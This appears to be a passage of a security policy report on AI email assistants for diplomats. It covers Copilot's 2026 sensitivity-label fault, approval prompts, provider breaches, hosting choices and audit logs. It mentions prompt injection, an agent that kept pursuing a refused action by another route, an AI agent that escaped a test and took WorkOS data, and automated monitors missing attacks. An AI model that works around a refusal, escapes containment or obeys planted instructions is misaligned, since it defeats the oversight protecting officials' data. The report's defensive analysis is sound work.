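Sensitivity labels can restrict what an assistant reads without anyone having to move the mail. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can write a rule that keeps Copilot from processing any email or document labelled "Confidential". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule with a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents.

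In January and February 2026, the rule failed in Sent Items and Drafts, where Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails even when administrators had set it up correctly. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" and tracked the fault as CW1226324. The inbox appears to have been safe, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that Copilot could presumably read whole threads in the affected folders, including incoming messages.

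Losing protection for the Sent Items and Drafts folders could expose sensitive material. An ambassador's Sent Items contain her reports to the ministry, and her Drafts may contain positions she has decided not to take.

Microsoft said the fault began on 21 January and issued an alert on 3 February. According to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault. On 19 February, it was still monitoring the rollout, which it expected to finish by 24 February. Some customers got the fix earlier, but the fault lasted about four weeks for those who waited longest.

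The fault may have lasted longer, because 21 January could be the date of the first complaint rather than of the update that caused it. Microsoft's public notices also don't give the number of organisations affected or emails Copilot processed, as TechInformed points out.

Microsoft replied that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but admitted that Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

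If Microsoft is right, nobody else at the ministry could use Copilot to read the ambassador's drafts. That is important, but it doesn't answer the main complaint. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that the question was whether the AI had permission to process the mail, whatever the user's clearance. The administrators had denied it that permission. It is also hard to see how the policies remained intact if Copilot ignored them, unless Microsoft means only that nobody's settings had changed.

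The reply does even less to address the risk of planted instructions, because an attacker who hijacks an assistant uses the official's own access, as in EchoLeak. A working label rule would have kept a hijacked Copilot away from labelled drafts, but the rule wasn't working during those weeks. There is no public evidence that an attacker exploited the fault. The Stack asked Microsoft whether Copilot had moved any data out of customers' organisations and got no direct answer.

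If the ministry keeps its most sensitive files in a system for which the assistant has no access token, a fault in Copilot's handling of sensitivity labels can't expose them. When a user of Microsoft's support forum asked how vulnerable such a fault left the company's other protections, Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that nothing can protect data from code changes, at Microsoft or elsewhere (Banerjee (2026), in *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*). That is true of data the assistant can technically reach.

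For everything else, the ministry could test the labels itself by putting a harmless labelled message in every folder and regularly asking the assistant about each one. Office365ITPros thought Microsoft could easily have tested Sent Items, since confidential messages obviously end up there.

### The case for asking a person

An official may know things that labels and recipient lists do not record. An ambassador, for example, knows whether she promised another delegation a document and whether her minister wanted a statement passed on. If the assistant asks for her approval before sending a message, she can stop one that the fixed rules would allow.

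The five governments' joint guidance calls for human approval before any act that has a high impact or is hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which acts those are, never the agent, because planted text could persuade the agent that a harmful act needs no approval.

Whether governments have the staff for this is in dispute. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" at a conference in Washington in October 2026. He wants AI tools to do the work and report back. Will reports that he also set conditions. Agents should have minimal privileges, and an agency should let them run without a person only if it has analysed its networks, manages risk well and keeps a properly isolated zone.

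Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people involved. He compared the situation to giving a child a gun, where the adult is still responsible for the consequences.

Phogat is right about responsibility, but a ministry would also be responsible for a harmful message that a tired official had approved. He gives governments a reason to want oversight, but he doesn't show that approval prompts provide it. Rojas's objection is strong against promises that a person will review every automated decision, like the one for the State Department's agents. It is weaker for an ambassador's outgoing mail. The ambassador or her secretary would have written those messages anyway, so reading a draft takes less staff time than working without the assistant.

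### How often people catch a dangerous request

The largest measurement of how often people approve permission prompts comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would have approved them too.

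Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers caught the command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Human review caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

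Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was explaining why it had made the automated check its default. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. An ambassador would probably do better than 13.6%, because she has more to lose and can understand an email to a foreign delegation more easily than most people can understand a computer command. However, no comparable test of officials seems to exist.

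Approval prompts are much more effective when they explain the consequences of a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a user study in which participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) with a conventional prompt, but only 29 (24.2%) with one that explained the consequences. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 103 of 120 instead of 110. For an ambassador's outgoing mail, stopping 37 more unsafe requests is worth refusing seven more legitimate ones.

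Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log with the same facts as the explanation reduced unsafe approvals to 39 of 120, and the remaining difference between the two could be due to chance.

Approval rates determine how much protection a prompt adds. Suppose each hostile message has a probability $q$ of making the assistant request a harmful act, and the official approves such a request with probability $a$. One message then succeeds with probability $qa$, and the number of messages needed for an even chance of success, given earlier as about $0.69/p$, becomes

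$$\frac{0.69}{qa}$$

If $q$ is 0.5%, an attacker needs 140 messages when there is no approval step. With one, the attacker needs only 160 if the official is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, but 570 if she approves 24.2% of unsafe requests. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and leaves out another benefit of approval steps, that a refused request can alert the ministry to the attack.

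Many people stop reading prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what would happen (some reports fell into both groups). These are all reports of failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

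A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. An assistant shouldn't stop asking an ambassador to approve outgoing mail just because she has approved the last fifty messages.

### Every step, or only what can't be undone

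If the assistant needed approval for every step, the ambassador would get a prompt for each mail search and calendar lookup in her morning request. By the time it tried to send something, she might be clicking without reading. Requiring approval only for irreversible acts would limit the prompts to a few important ones.

An official can delete a bad draft or move a message back to its folder, but she can't recall an email that another government has read. Some actions only look reversible, such as accepting a meeting. If the assistant accepts one by mistake, she can cancel it, but the other side has already learned when she was free.

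A rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions would normally let the assistant read private mail without asking, because reading changes nothing. But OpenAI notes that approval at the "send" step doesn't undo a sensitive read or prevent disclosure by another route. Limiting which folders the assistant can read and which channels it can use to send information out addresses that risk better than approval prompts would.

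An approval rule can also fail to cover harmful acts. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on an agent that could make payments, assuming that each approval request made the user more likely to approve the next one. When the agent asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from acts that the policy allowed without approval. Splitting a payment into small pieces worked every time unless the policy also limited the total. For an ambassador's office, a comparable safeguard would be a daily limit on the number of messages the assistant may send without approval.

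Another option is for the user to approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products and research systems that request this kind of approval, and others that group related actions into one decision or ask only when an agent tries to leave its sandbox. People seem to read plans more carefully than individual permission requests, since Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of those requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to security, such as a poor approach to the task. The ambassador could approve a plan before the assistant opened any mail, and the software would ask again before the assistant departed from it.

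Before the ambassador approves an action, she needs to see what it will do. For an email, that means the full text, every recipient's address and any attachments. Ordinary software should take these details directly from the tool call, because a manipulated model's summary of the message could be misleading. She should also be able to edit a draft, not just accept or reject it.

When an official refuses an action, the assistant has to stop attempting it. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If the ambassador refuses to let a document be sent to an outsider, the assistant shouldn't be allowed to try sharing it through a link instead.

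Automated checks could catch some of what she misses, but they can fail too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with artificial attacks on coding work, and the check missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI advises that a model's judgement should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. The ministry's negotiating instructions must not be sent abroad automatically, so this needs a fixed rule as well.

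## What if the assistant's provider is the target?

An approval prompt can only stop actions that the ambassador's own assistant proposes. A spy who steals the assistant's access token from the company that runs it may be able to use the token himself, without fooling a model or triggering a prompt.

Breaking into the assistant's provider is usually harder than sending an official a malicious email, but it can give an attacker access to much more. A provider may hold access tokens for thousands of mailboxes, along with officials' requests, the mail the assistant retrieved to answer them, stored memories and logs. The requests alone could be useful to another government. For example, an ambassador who asks three times in a week what her ministry has said about steel tariffs reveals that she expects trouble over them.

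### From the mail host to the model

A request to an assistant can pass through three kinds of company. The mail host, such as Google or Microsoft, stores the mailbox and controls access to it. A connecting service holds the access token, fetches the mail and passes it to the model. The model company runs the model and returns its output.

| Point in the chain | What it may hold | What an intruder could reach |
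|---|---|---|
| Mail host | All mail and calendars, and the systems that check logins | Potentially any mailbox it hosts, with or without an assistant |
| Connecting service | Access tokens, retrieved text, memories, logs | Every connected mailbox, within the scope of its token |
| Model company | Prompts, including any mail in them, and answers | Whatever the company has kept, and perhaps new requests as they arrive |

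One company often does several of these jobs. Microsoft hosts the mail that Copilot reads and also runs Copilot. When a user connects Gmail to ChatGPT, Google is the mail host and OpenAI does the rest.

The mail host's share of the risk exists even if the ministry never buys an assistant. Each further company adds to it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every company in the chain has an independent 2% chance each year of an intrusion that exposes the ambassador's mail. With the mail host alone, her risk is 2%. With three companies it is

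$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

Using one company for everything avoids that increase, but an intruder there might get everything at once.

An intruder with a stolen token that allows sending could also write to other governments from the ambassador's account. An intruder who controlled the connecting service could change the assistant's standing instructions and distort the summaries it gives every official who uses it. No public case of this seems to exist.

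### Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard

In May and June 2023, hackers read the mail of several senior officials who managed American relations with China, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador in Beijing. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, attributes the intrusion to Storm-0558, a group affiliated with China. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts.

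The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department eventually identified 13 compromised accounts, an average of roughly 4,600 emails each. Some of the accounts belonged to staff who were preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

Storm-0558 could get into the officials' accounts without their passwords because it had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign access tokens. With the key, it could make tokens that Microsoft's systems accepted as genuine. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, it also worked for office accounts. The Board concluded that the group could have entered "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

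The case shows how much a spy can gain from one company that serves many governments. It is a poor argument against AI assistants in particular, because none was involved. Restricting an assistant to certain folders or recipients would have made no difference, and a ministry that had banned AI would have been just as exposed if Microsoft hosted its mail.

When Microsoft cancelled the key, the group almost immediately began phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Apparently it wanted those officials' mail and would use any available method to get it.

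The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The State Department noticed the theft before Microsoft did, and nine months later Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key. But Joyce (2024), a Board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had since seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its foundations, including a company-wide security programme.

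By then Microsoft had disclosed another intrusion, by a different state's hackers. In January 2024 it announced that Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group also known as APT29, had reached corporate email accounts that the Board calls "highly-sensitive", as well as source code and internal systems. Google tentatively linked the same group to the operation against Keir Giles. The stolen mail included messages to and from Microsoft executives and correspondence with US government agencies.

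The emails Midnight Blizzard stole matter to a ministry because customers share sensitive information with their suppliers. A ministry's request for technical help may describe how its systems are set up, or even include a password. An intruder who reads the provider's own email could later use that information against the ministry without breaking into the systems that run the assistant.

### Tokens stolen from AI products

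The 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft came closer to an attack on an assistant. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) describes Salesloft's product Drift as an AI chat agent. Companies connected Drift to their customer records at Salesforce, and some also connected it to their email.

According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June. In August they used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders then searched this data for passwords and keys that might open other systems.

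On 9 August the attackers also read email in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. They could only get into accounts whose users had connected them to Drift, not other accounts at the same organisation, and they did not breach Google's own systems. This is a reason for a ministry to connect only the officials who need an assistant, because a stolen token for one mailbox doesn't give access to a colleague's mailbox.

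Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues widened the warning and told customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen. A ministry that waited for proof that its own mail was affected would have left its tokens working for longer.

The clearest case of 2026 involved Context, a small AI company that had offered consumers an assistant whose agents could act in their other accounts. In March, intruders entered Context's servers and probably took some users' tokens, according to the company's *Security Update* (2026). The intruders appear to have used one of the tokens to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a company that hosts websites.

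Vercel wasn't a customer of Context, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings apparently permitted. The intruder took over the employee's account and used it to reach some of Vercel's internal systems. From there, the intruder got login details belonging to some of Vercel's customers (Help Net Security, *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, 2026), who may never have heard of Context.

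The security company Hudson Rock found that password-stealing malware had infected a Context employee's computer in February, and records suggested the employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock thinks the infection gave the attackers their way in, but Context hasn't confirmed it.

Context noticed the intrusion in March and warned one customer. It did not learn until April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Vercel estimated that the breach could affect hundreds of users in many organisations, and most of those users presumably had no warning for about a month.

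An official or aide could easily make the Vercel employee's mistake. The Republican aide who put years of text messages into a personal Claude account was also using a tool his office hadn't connected. A ministry can prevent at least the Vercel version of this mistake by setting its mail system to refuse tokens to any application its administrators haven't approved.

### Which other breaches of 2026 are comparable?

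Several other breaches this year followed a similar pattern, though they didn't involve a mailbox assistant. In June, intruders stole tokens from Klue, which sells information about business competitors, and used them to take customers' Salesforce data. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the victims included at least five security companies. These companies knew more about such attacks than most ministries do, but they still depended on Klue to protect the tokens.

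In October, spies used the same kind of route. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) blamed Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, for misusing the credentials of a backup service from ConnectWise, an IT company. Customers had given the service access to their Microsoft 365 accounts to back up their data. The group usually takes mail and other data through Microsoft Graph, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026). Copilot also gets its data through Microsoft Graph.

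IntelFusions makes the damage sound larger than it was by writing that the hackers used the service to "reach" more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 systems. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins. Microsoft said most of the group's targeting failed, but that the group had gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) lists government among the sectors that Storm-0940 has breached since September.

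The ConnectWise case is only an analogy, because the AI agents in it belonged to the attackers, but it is still the best recent evidence that a state will go through a service connected to many customers to reach them all at once. An assistant provider that holds tokens for government mailboxes would be at least as attractive a target as a backup company.

Two further incidents in October show that not every breach at an AI supplier exposes mail. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, warned that intruders might have obtained keys belonging to 1.4% of its users for other companies' models, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). A thief could run a model with such a key at the victim's expense, but the key wouldn't normally give access to a mailbox.

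An intruder took records from the sales and support systems of WorkOS, which supplies logins and connections for other companies' applications and agents. The records included excerpts from support conversations, the kind of material that made Microsoft's own email valuable to attackers. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explains that the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test. The researcher deleted the data.

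| Case | Was an assistant involved? | Did the intruder reach mail? |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, 2023 | No | Yes, including senior officials' mail |
| Midnight Blizzard, disclosed 2024 | No | Yes, Microsoft's own mail |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | An AI chat product, not a mailbox assistant | Yes, in a few accounts |
| Context and Vercel, 2026 | Yes | Took over a work account, which would normally include mail |
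| Klue, 2026 | No | None reported |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | Only the attackers' own agents | Unclear, though the group usually takes mail |
| OpenCode, 2026 | A coding agent | None reported |
| WorkOS, 2026 | Only the researcher's escaped agent | No, but some support conversations |

Spies have stolen officials' mail from a provider, and an unknown intruder has used a token from an AI assistant to enter a company's accounts. No case described here is known to involve a spy taking an official's mail through an AI assistant's provider, but nothing technical would stop a spy from combining the two methods.

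### Insiders and legal orders

An attacker may already work for the provider. An engineer who can inspect stored requests to fix a fault might also look up a particular ambassador's requests. A foreign intelligence service could recruit that engineer, as Saudi Arabia recruited Ahmad Abouammo, a manager at Twitter, who looked into the accounts of the kingdom's critics. An American jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent.

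Investigators may also find it hard to rule out an insider. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses for how its signing key was stolen, including one that an employee took the key when Microsoft created it. No public evidence shows that this happened. A ministry can ask a provider how many employees can read the ministry's data, whether a second person has to approve each access, and whether the provider will tell the ministry about it.

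Governments can also get data from a provider by legal order. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company that receives a valid order must produce data it possesses or controls, even if it keeps the data abroad. Courts can forbid the company to tell its customer about the order. The risk is greatest for an official negotiating with the provider's government.

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's documents inviolable "wherever they may be", so the ministry might have a good legal objection to an order requiring the provider to disclose them. But it can object only if it knows about the order. A provider that holds no readable copy has little to hand over, which protects the ministry better than a promise to fight the order in court.

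A government can also cut off access to an assistant. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company suspended them. A foreign ministry whose assistant depended on either model would have had to find another, even if its mailboxes were well protected.

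### How StateChat lost its model

The State Department had to replace a model without any intrusion or foreign order. On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed all government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over limits on the use of its technology. The department moved StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Employees who had built their own versions on Claude had until 6 March to switch.

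Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. The data therefore didn't cover the previous 22 months of world affairs, though StateChat could still draw on recent cables. A memo quoted by CGTN (2026) called the choice of GPT-4.1 a solution "for now".

A rushed change of model can also affect security. Peters-Gill and colleagues found undefended GPT-4.1 much easier to attack than the average model they tested, though that doesn't show it is easier to deceive than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The department would have learned little about the replacement from any tests it had run on Claude.

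The department could make the change quickly because it runs StateChat itself and only had to replace the underlying model. Other systems are more closely tied to one supplier. Scientific American reports that the Pentagon has to remove Claude from each connected system separately, and that any replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can handle classified data. A ministry that gets its mail, assistant and model in one package might have to replace all three.

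The government's position on Anthropic was still unsettled six months later. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that in early September the commerce secretary suggested the company and the president were "in tune", while the Pentagon's Emil Michael said it was still officially a supply-chain risk. Within a week, FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported that the company was offering a new model on its government platform.

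Technical staff can't control decisions like these. The State Department's *Bureau of Diplomatic Technology (DT)* (2025), part of the department's manual, makes the chief information officer responsible for managing supply-chain risk, but the order to drop Claude came from the president. Staff can, however, keep a second model approved and tested with the ministry's own tools, so that a sudden change doesn't force them to accept whichever model is available.

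### What each hosting choice protects

Suppliers and governments have several ways to reduce what a provider holds or who can get at it. They protect different parts of the chain:

| Choice | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Government-only cloud | The mail host or model company, if its service runs there | Connecting services outside it, and faults in systems shared with other customers |
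| Customer-held encryption keys | Stored data at the mail host or connecting service | Text the assistant is using, and mail opened with a valid token |
| No retention | Old prompts and answers at the company that deletes them | The mailbox, the tokens and new requests |
| European hosting | Data at the companies whose servers are in Europe, against some legal demands | Stolen tokens, and orders to a foreign parent company |
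| Local model | Prompts and answers, because no model company receives them | The mail host, the tokens and the ministry's own servers |

A government-only cloud separates agencies from a provider's other customers and may restrict which employees can work on it. Anthropic sells one, and its *Claude for Government is now generally available* announces early access to a version that works with Microsoft 365. In *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, Kelley (2026) reports that OpenAI sells agencies a form of ChatGPT Enterprise that has passed FedRAMP, the US government's security review for cloud services.

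Such approval is useful but doesn't guarantee that the provider has separated everything that matters from its other customers' systems. The State Department was already paying for Microsoft's government licence when Storm-0558 stole its email. The Cyber Safety Review Board later recommended updating FedRAMP and specially reviewing approved services after serious incidents. A ministry should ask which login systems and signing keys its cloud shares with ordinary customers, because a shared key could undo the separation.

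Encryption helps only if the intruder can't get the service to decrypt the data. In the usual arrangement, the ministry controls a key, but the provider's software uses it whenever an authorised user opens a message. This protects the data if a disk is stolen, and the ministry can withdraw the key if it changes supplier. This arrangement wouldn't have stopped the Storm-0558 hackers, who used forged tokens to pass as authorised users. Vercel had also encrypted its stored settings, but an intruder could still read those that customers hadn't marked as sensitive.

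A stricter arrangement lets only the ministry's own devices decrypt mail. Anyone who broke into the mail host, or obtained messages from it by court order, would then be unable to read them. An assistant on the provider's servers couldn't read them either, so the ministry has to choose, for each message or folder, between this encryption and the assistant's help.

Under a no-retention policy, the model company deletes each request and answer once processing ends, leaving no archive for an intruder to steal or a court to demand later. The ministry needs the same promise from the connecting service, which may keep its own copies. The ministry also has to give up stored memory or keep it elsewhere. But deletion removes evidence that could help investigate an intrusion. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the Storm-0558 intrusion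 might have begun earlier than the surviving records showed.

European hosting mainly limits foreign governments' legal control over the assistant, and it works best when the provider is also European. The CLOUD Act can still apply if an American company owns the servers, and an export order can still cut off access to an American model. Hosting location does little to stop hackers. Storm-0558's victims included organisations in the UK and accounts linked to Western Europe, and the key the group used worked wherever the mailbox was hosted. European hosting might have eased the European Parliament's worry about where its members' data went, but Parliament would still have needed to know what the provider did with the data.

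A local model runs on computers the ministry controls, so no outside model company sees the requests, and nobody abroad can switch it off. There is a little evidence that this separation works. Context says the breach didn't affect its business product, which runs on customers' own systems. The product was also separate from the consumer service in other ways, so its location may not be the only reason it was unaffected.

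The ministry then takes over the provider's job of keeping intruders out, and a small foreign ministry may do that worse than Microsoft or Google. It is also limited to models it can download, though these aren't necessarily easier to deceive. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, two Chinese models that anyone can download, resisted the email attacks tested by Zhao and colleagues better than OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did. But if Microsoft or Google still hosts the mailbox, running the model locally won't prevent another breach like Storm-0558's.

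None of these choices stops planted instructions, because the hostile email reaches the model wherever the model runs. Local hosting doesn't prevent false summaries, but it can make theft harder because the ministry can block the assistant's outside connections, including those made by background processing of the kind ReLeak exploited on Microsoft's servers.

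## What can audit logs show afterwards?

Suppose the other delegation in the ambassador's talks makes an offer just above her fallback terms, and her ministry suspects that someone has read her instructions. A stolen token, an indiscreet colleague or a lucky guess could explain the offer. To find out whether the assistant leaked the instructions, investigators need its audit log, a record of what it read and did, for whom and when.

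### Reconstructing one morning

A useful log lets investigators follow events from the ambassador's request to whatever left the mailbox:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The user's request | What did she ask for? |
| Every item retrieved, with its sender | Which strangers' text reached the model, and which secrets sat beside it? |
| Each tool call, with its arguments (details such as search terms and recipients) | What exactly did the assistant look for, change or send? |
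| Each approval | Did she agree to the action, and what did the prompt show her? |
| Any data sent out | What left, and where did it go? |

They also need the answer the assistant displayed, because a false summary may leave no other trace.

Now suppose the log for that morning contains only "08:02, assistant read mailbox". The entry would look the same on a day when nothing went wrong. Investigators couldn't tell which of the forty new messages the assistant read, so they couldn't identify the hostile sender or look for his messages in other mailboxes. They also couldn't tell whether the assistant opened the negotiating instructions, or whether the ambassador had asked it to. The log wouldn't show a web request that sent her terms abroad. The ministry might have to assume that the other side had everything the assistant could access, and change its negotiating position unnecessarily.

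A full log might show that the official asked for a summary, that one of the forty messages came from an unfamiliar address, and that the assistant then searched for the instructions and contacted an outside website. The ministry would then know which file it had lost and when, and could warn other officials who had heard from the same sender. If the log showed that the assistant hadn't opened the instructions for a month, investigators could concentrate on the possibility that an indiscreet colleague had disclosed them.

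### How the State Department noticed Storm-0558

The best evidence for keeping detailed records comes from Storm-0558's theft of officials' mail. The State Department's security staff discovered the theft through MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes on Microsoft's Exchange Online. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, they had used the log to list every application that accessed the department's mail and to learn how each one normally behaved.

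On 16 June 2023, a day after the staff first noticed something odd, a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi" produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. CISA later reproduced most of the hackers' method and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in this log.

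The department had the log only because it paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, which few if any other victims had. Microsoft turned the log on for the Commerce Department after the intrusion, so the log captured only new activity. Microsoft first told Commerce that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, but records it supplied later showed that they had had access since 6 June. The British victims had no detailed logs either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found it harder to check Microsoft's account.

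Buying the licence alone wouldn't have been enough. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, because it was so large.

### How access to logs changed

The Board wanted cloud providers to stop charging extra for security logs. Microsoft had already promised in July 2023 to add more kinds of record to its standard audit service and keep them for 180 days instead of 90, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Concurs with CISA, Expands Audit Capabilities in Purview Product* (2023). After a six-month pilot, CISA announced that every federal agency using the service would get the expanded logs, whatever its licence. A CISA guide (2025) then explained how to use the new records of mail accessed, mail sent and searches.

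The expanded logs are free but can still be expensive to use. Microsoft warns that they can increase the data flowing into a customer's own security systems up to tenfold.

In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget replaced the federal logging rules. Its *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) directs executive agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must help investigators determine who acted, which items they opened, changed or destroyed, and how much data an incident affected. The rules cover systems that contractors run for an agency, but not national security systems.

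OMB thought the old rules had made agencies store vast amounts of data without a clear use. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) reports that at least one analyst feared the change would cause harm. The new rules are inconsistent about searchable logs. Agencies must reach OMB's "Advanced" level within 320 days of CISA's detailed guidance, but that level requires only three months of searchable logs. CISA released the guidance in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, so the deadline falls in mid-2027.

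OMB's memo discusses AI as a tool for attackers and for the people who analyse logs. It doesn't cover what an AI agent's own log should contain, though its requirement to identify the items accessed applies to assistants too. Australian advice is more specific. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to log agents' actions and outcomes, set alerts for unusual behaviour, and have a way to stop an agent. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that a new addition to the Australian government's own AI guidance also calls for "auditable decision records" and monitoring of tool use.

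### What Copilot and Gemini record

According to Microsoft, an organisation that has turned on its standard auditing gets Copilot audit records without further setup. Each record identifies the user and the time, and lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed. For each item, the record can include the sensitivity label, whether Copilot read, created or changed the item, and whether a policy blocked access. Records can also include the model's name and version and whether Copilot searched the web.

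One field in the audit log marks any item in which Microsoft detected planted instructions. A marked item would give investigators an excellent lead. Attacks that get past the detector presumably leave the field unmarked, so the absence of a mark is only weak evidence that there was no attack.

In June 2024, Google introduced a log entry for each Drive file that Gemini reads to answer a question (Google, 2024). Fifteen months later, Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced a log entry for Gemini's access to a user's messages, which names Gemini as the acting application. Google added logs for Gemini Notebook in September 2026, according to its *Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console* (2026).

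Gemini's main log, described in Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events*, includes the user, the time, the device and the kind of action, such as summarising a thread, but not the text of the request or the items Gemini read. Investigators have to match these entries with the separate Gmail and Drive logs.

| What investigators need | Microsoft Copilot | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The request | An identifier, with the text in a separate tool | The kind of action, but no text listed |
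| Items read | Identifier, name and label | Entries in the Gmail and Drive logs |
| Tool calls with arguments | Actions on items and add-ons used, but no arguments listed | The action, but no arguments listed |
| Approval | Not listed | Not listed |
| Data sent out | Use of web search, with sent mail in another log | Not listed |

Neither company says its list of fields is complete, so the products may record more. Staff can read the text of prompts and answers in Microsoft's separate tool only if the organisation has set up the necessary permissions and policies, so a ministry should do this in advance.

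The missing sender details are a small problem because an investigator can use an email's identifier to look up who sent it, unless someone has deleted the message. The missing approvals matter more because a message that the ambassador read and approved may look the same as one the assistant sent on its own. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* reports that Microsoft has also had to correct Copilot audit records that lacked some file details, so an assistant may have accessed a file even if the log has no entry for it.

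Microsoft charges for each audit record from other companies' AI applications and keeps the records for 180 days. A ministry that connects another supplier's assistant to Microsoft mail may therefore have to pay extra for audit records again. Microsoft can reasonably argue that the Board's recommendation applied only to a provider's own services, but the ministry should still include the charge when it compares prices.

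### Actions in the user's name

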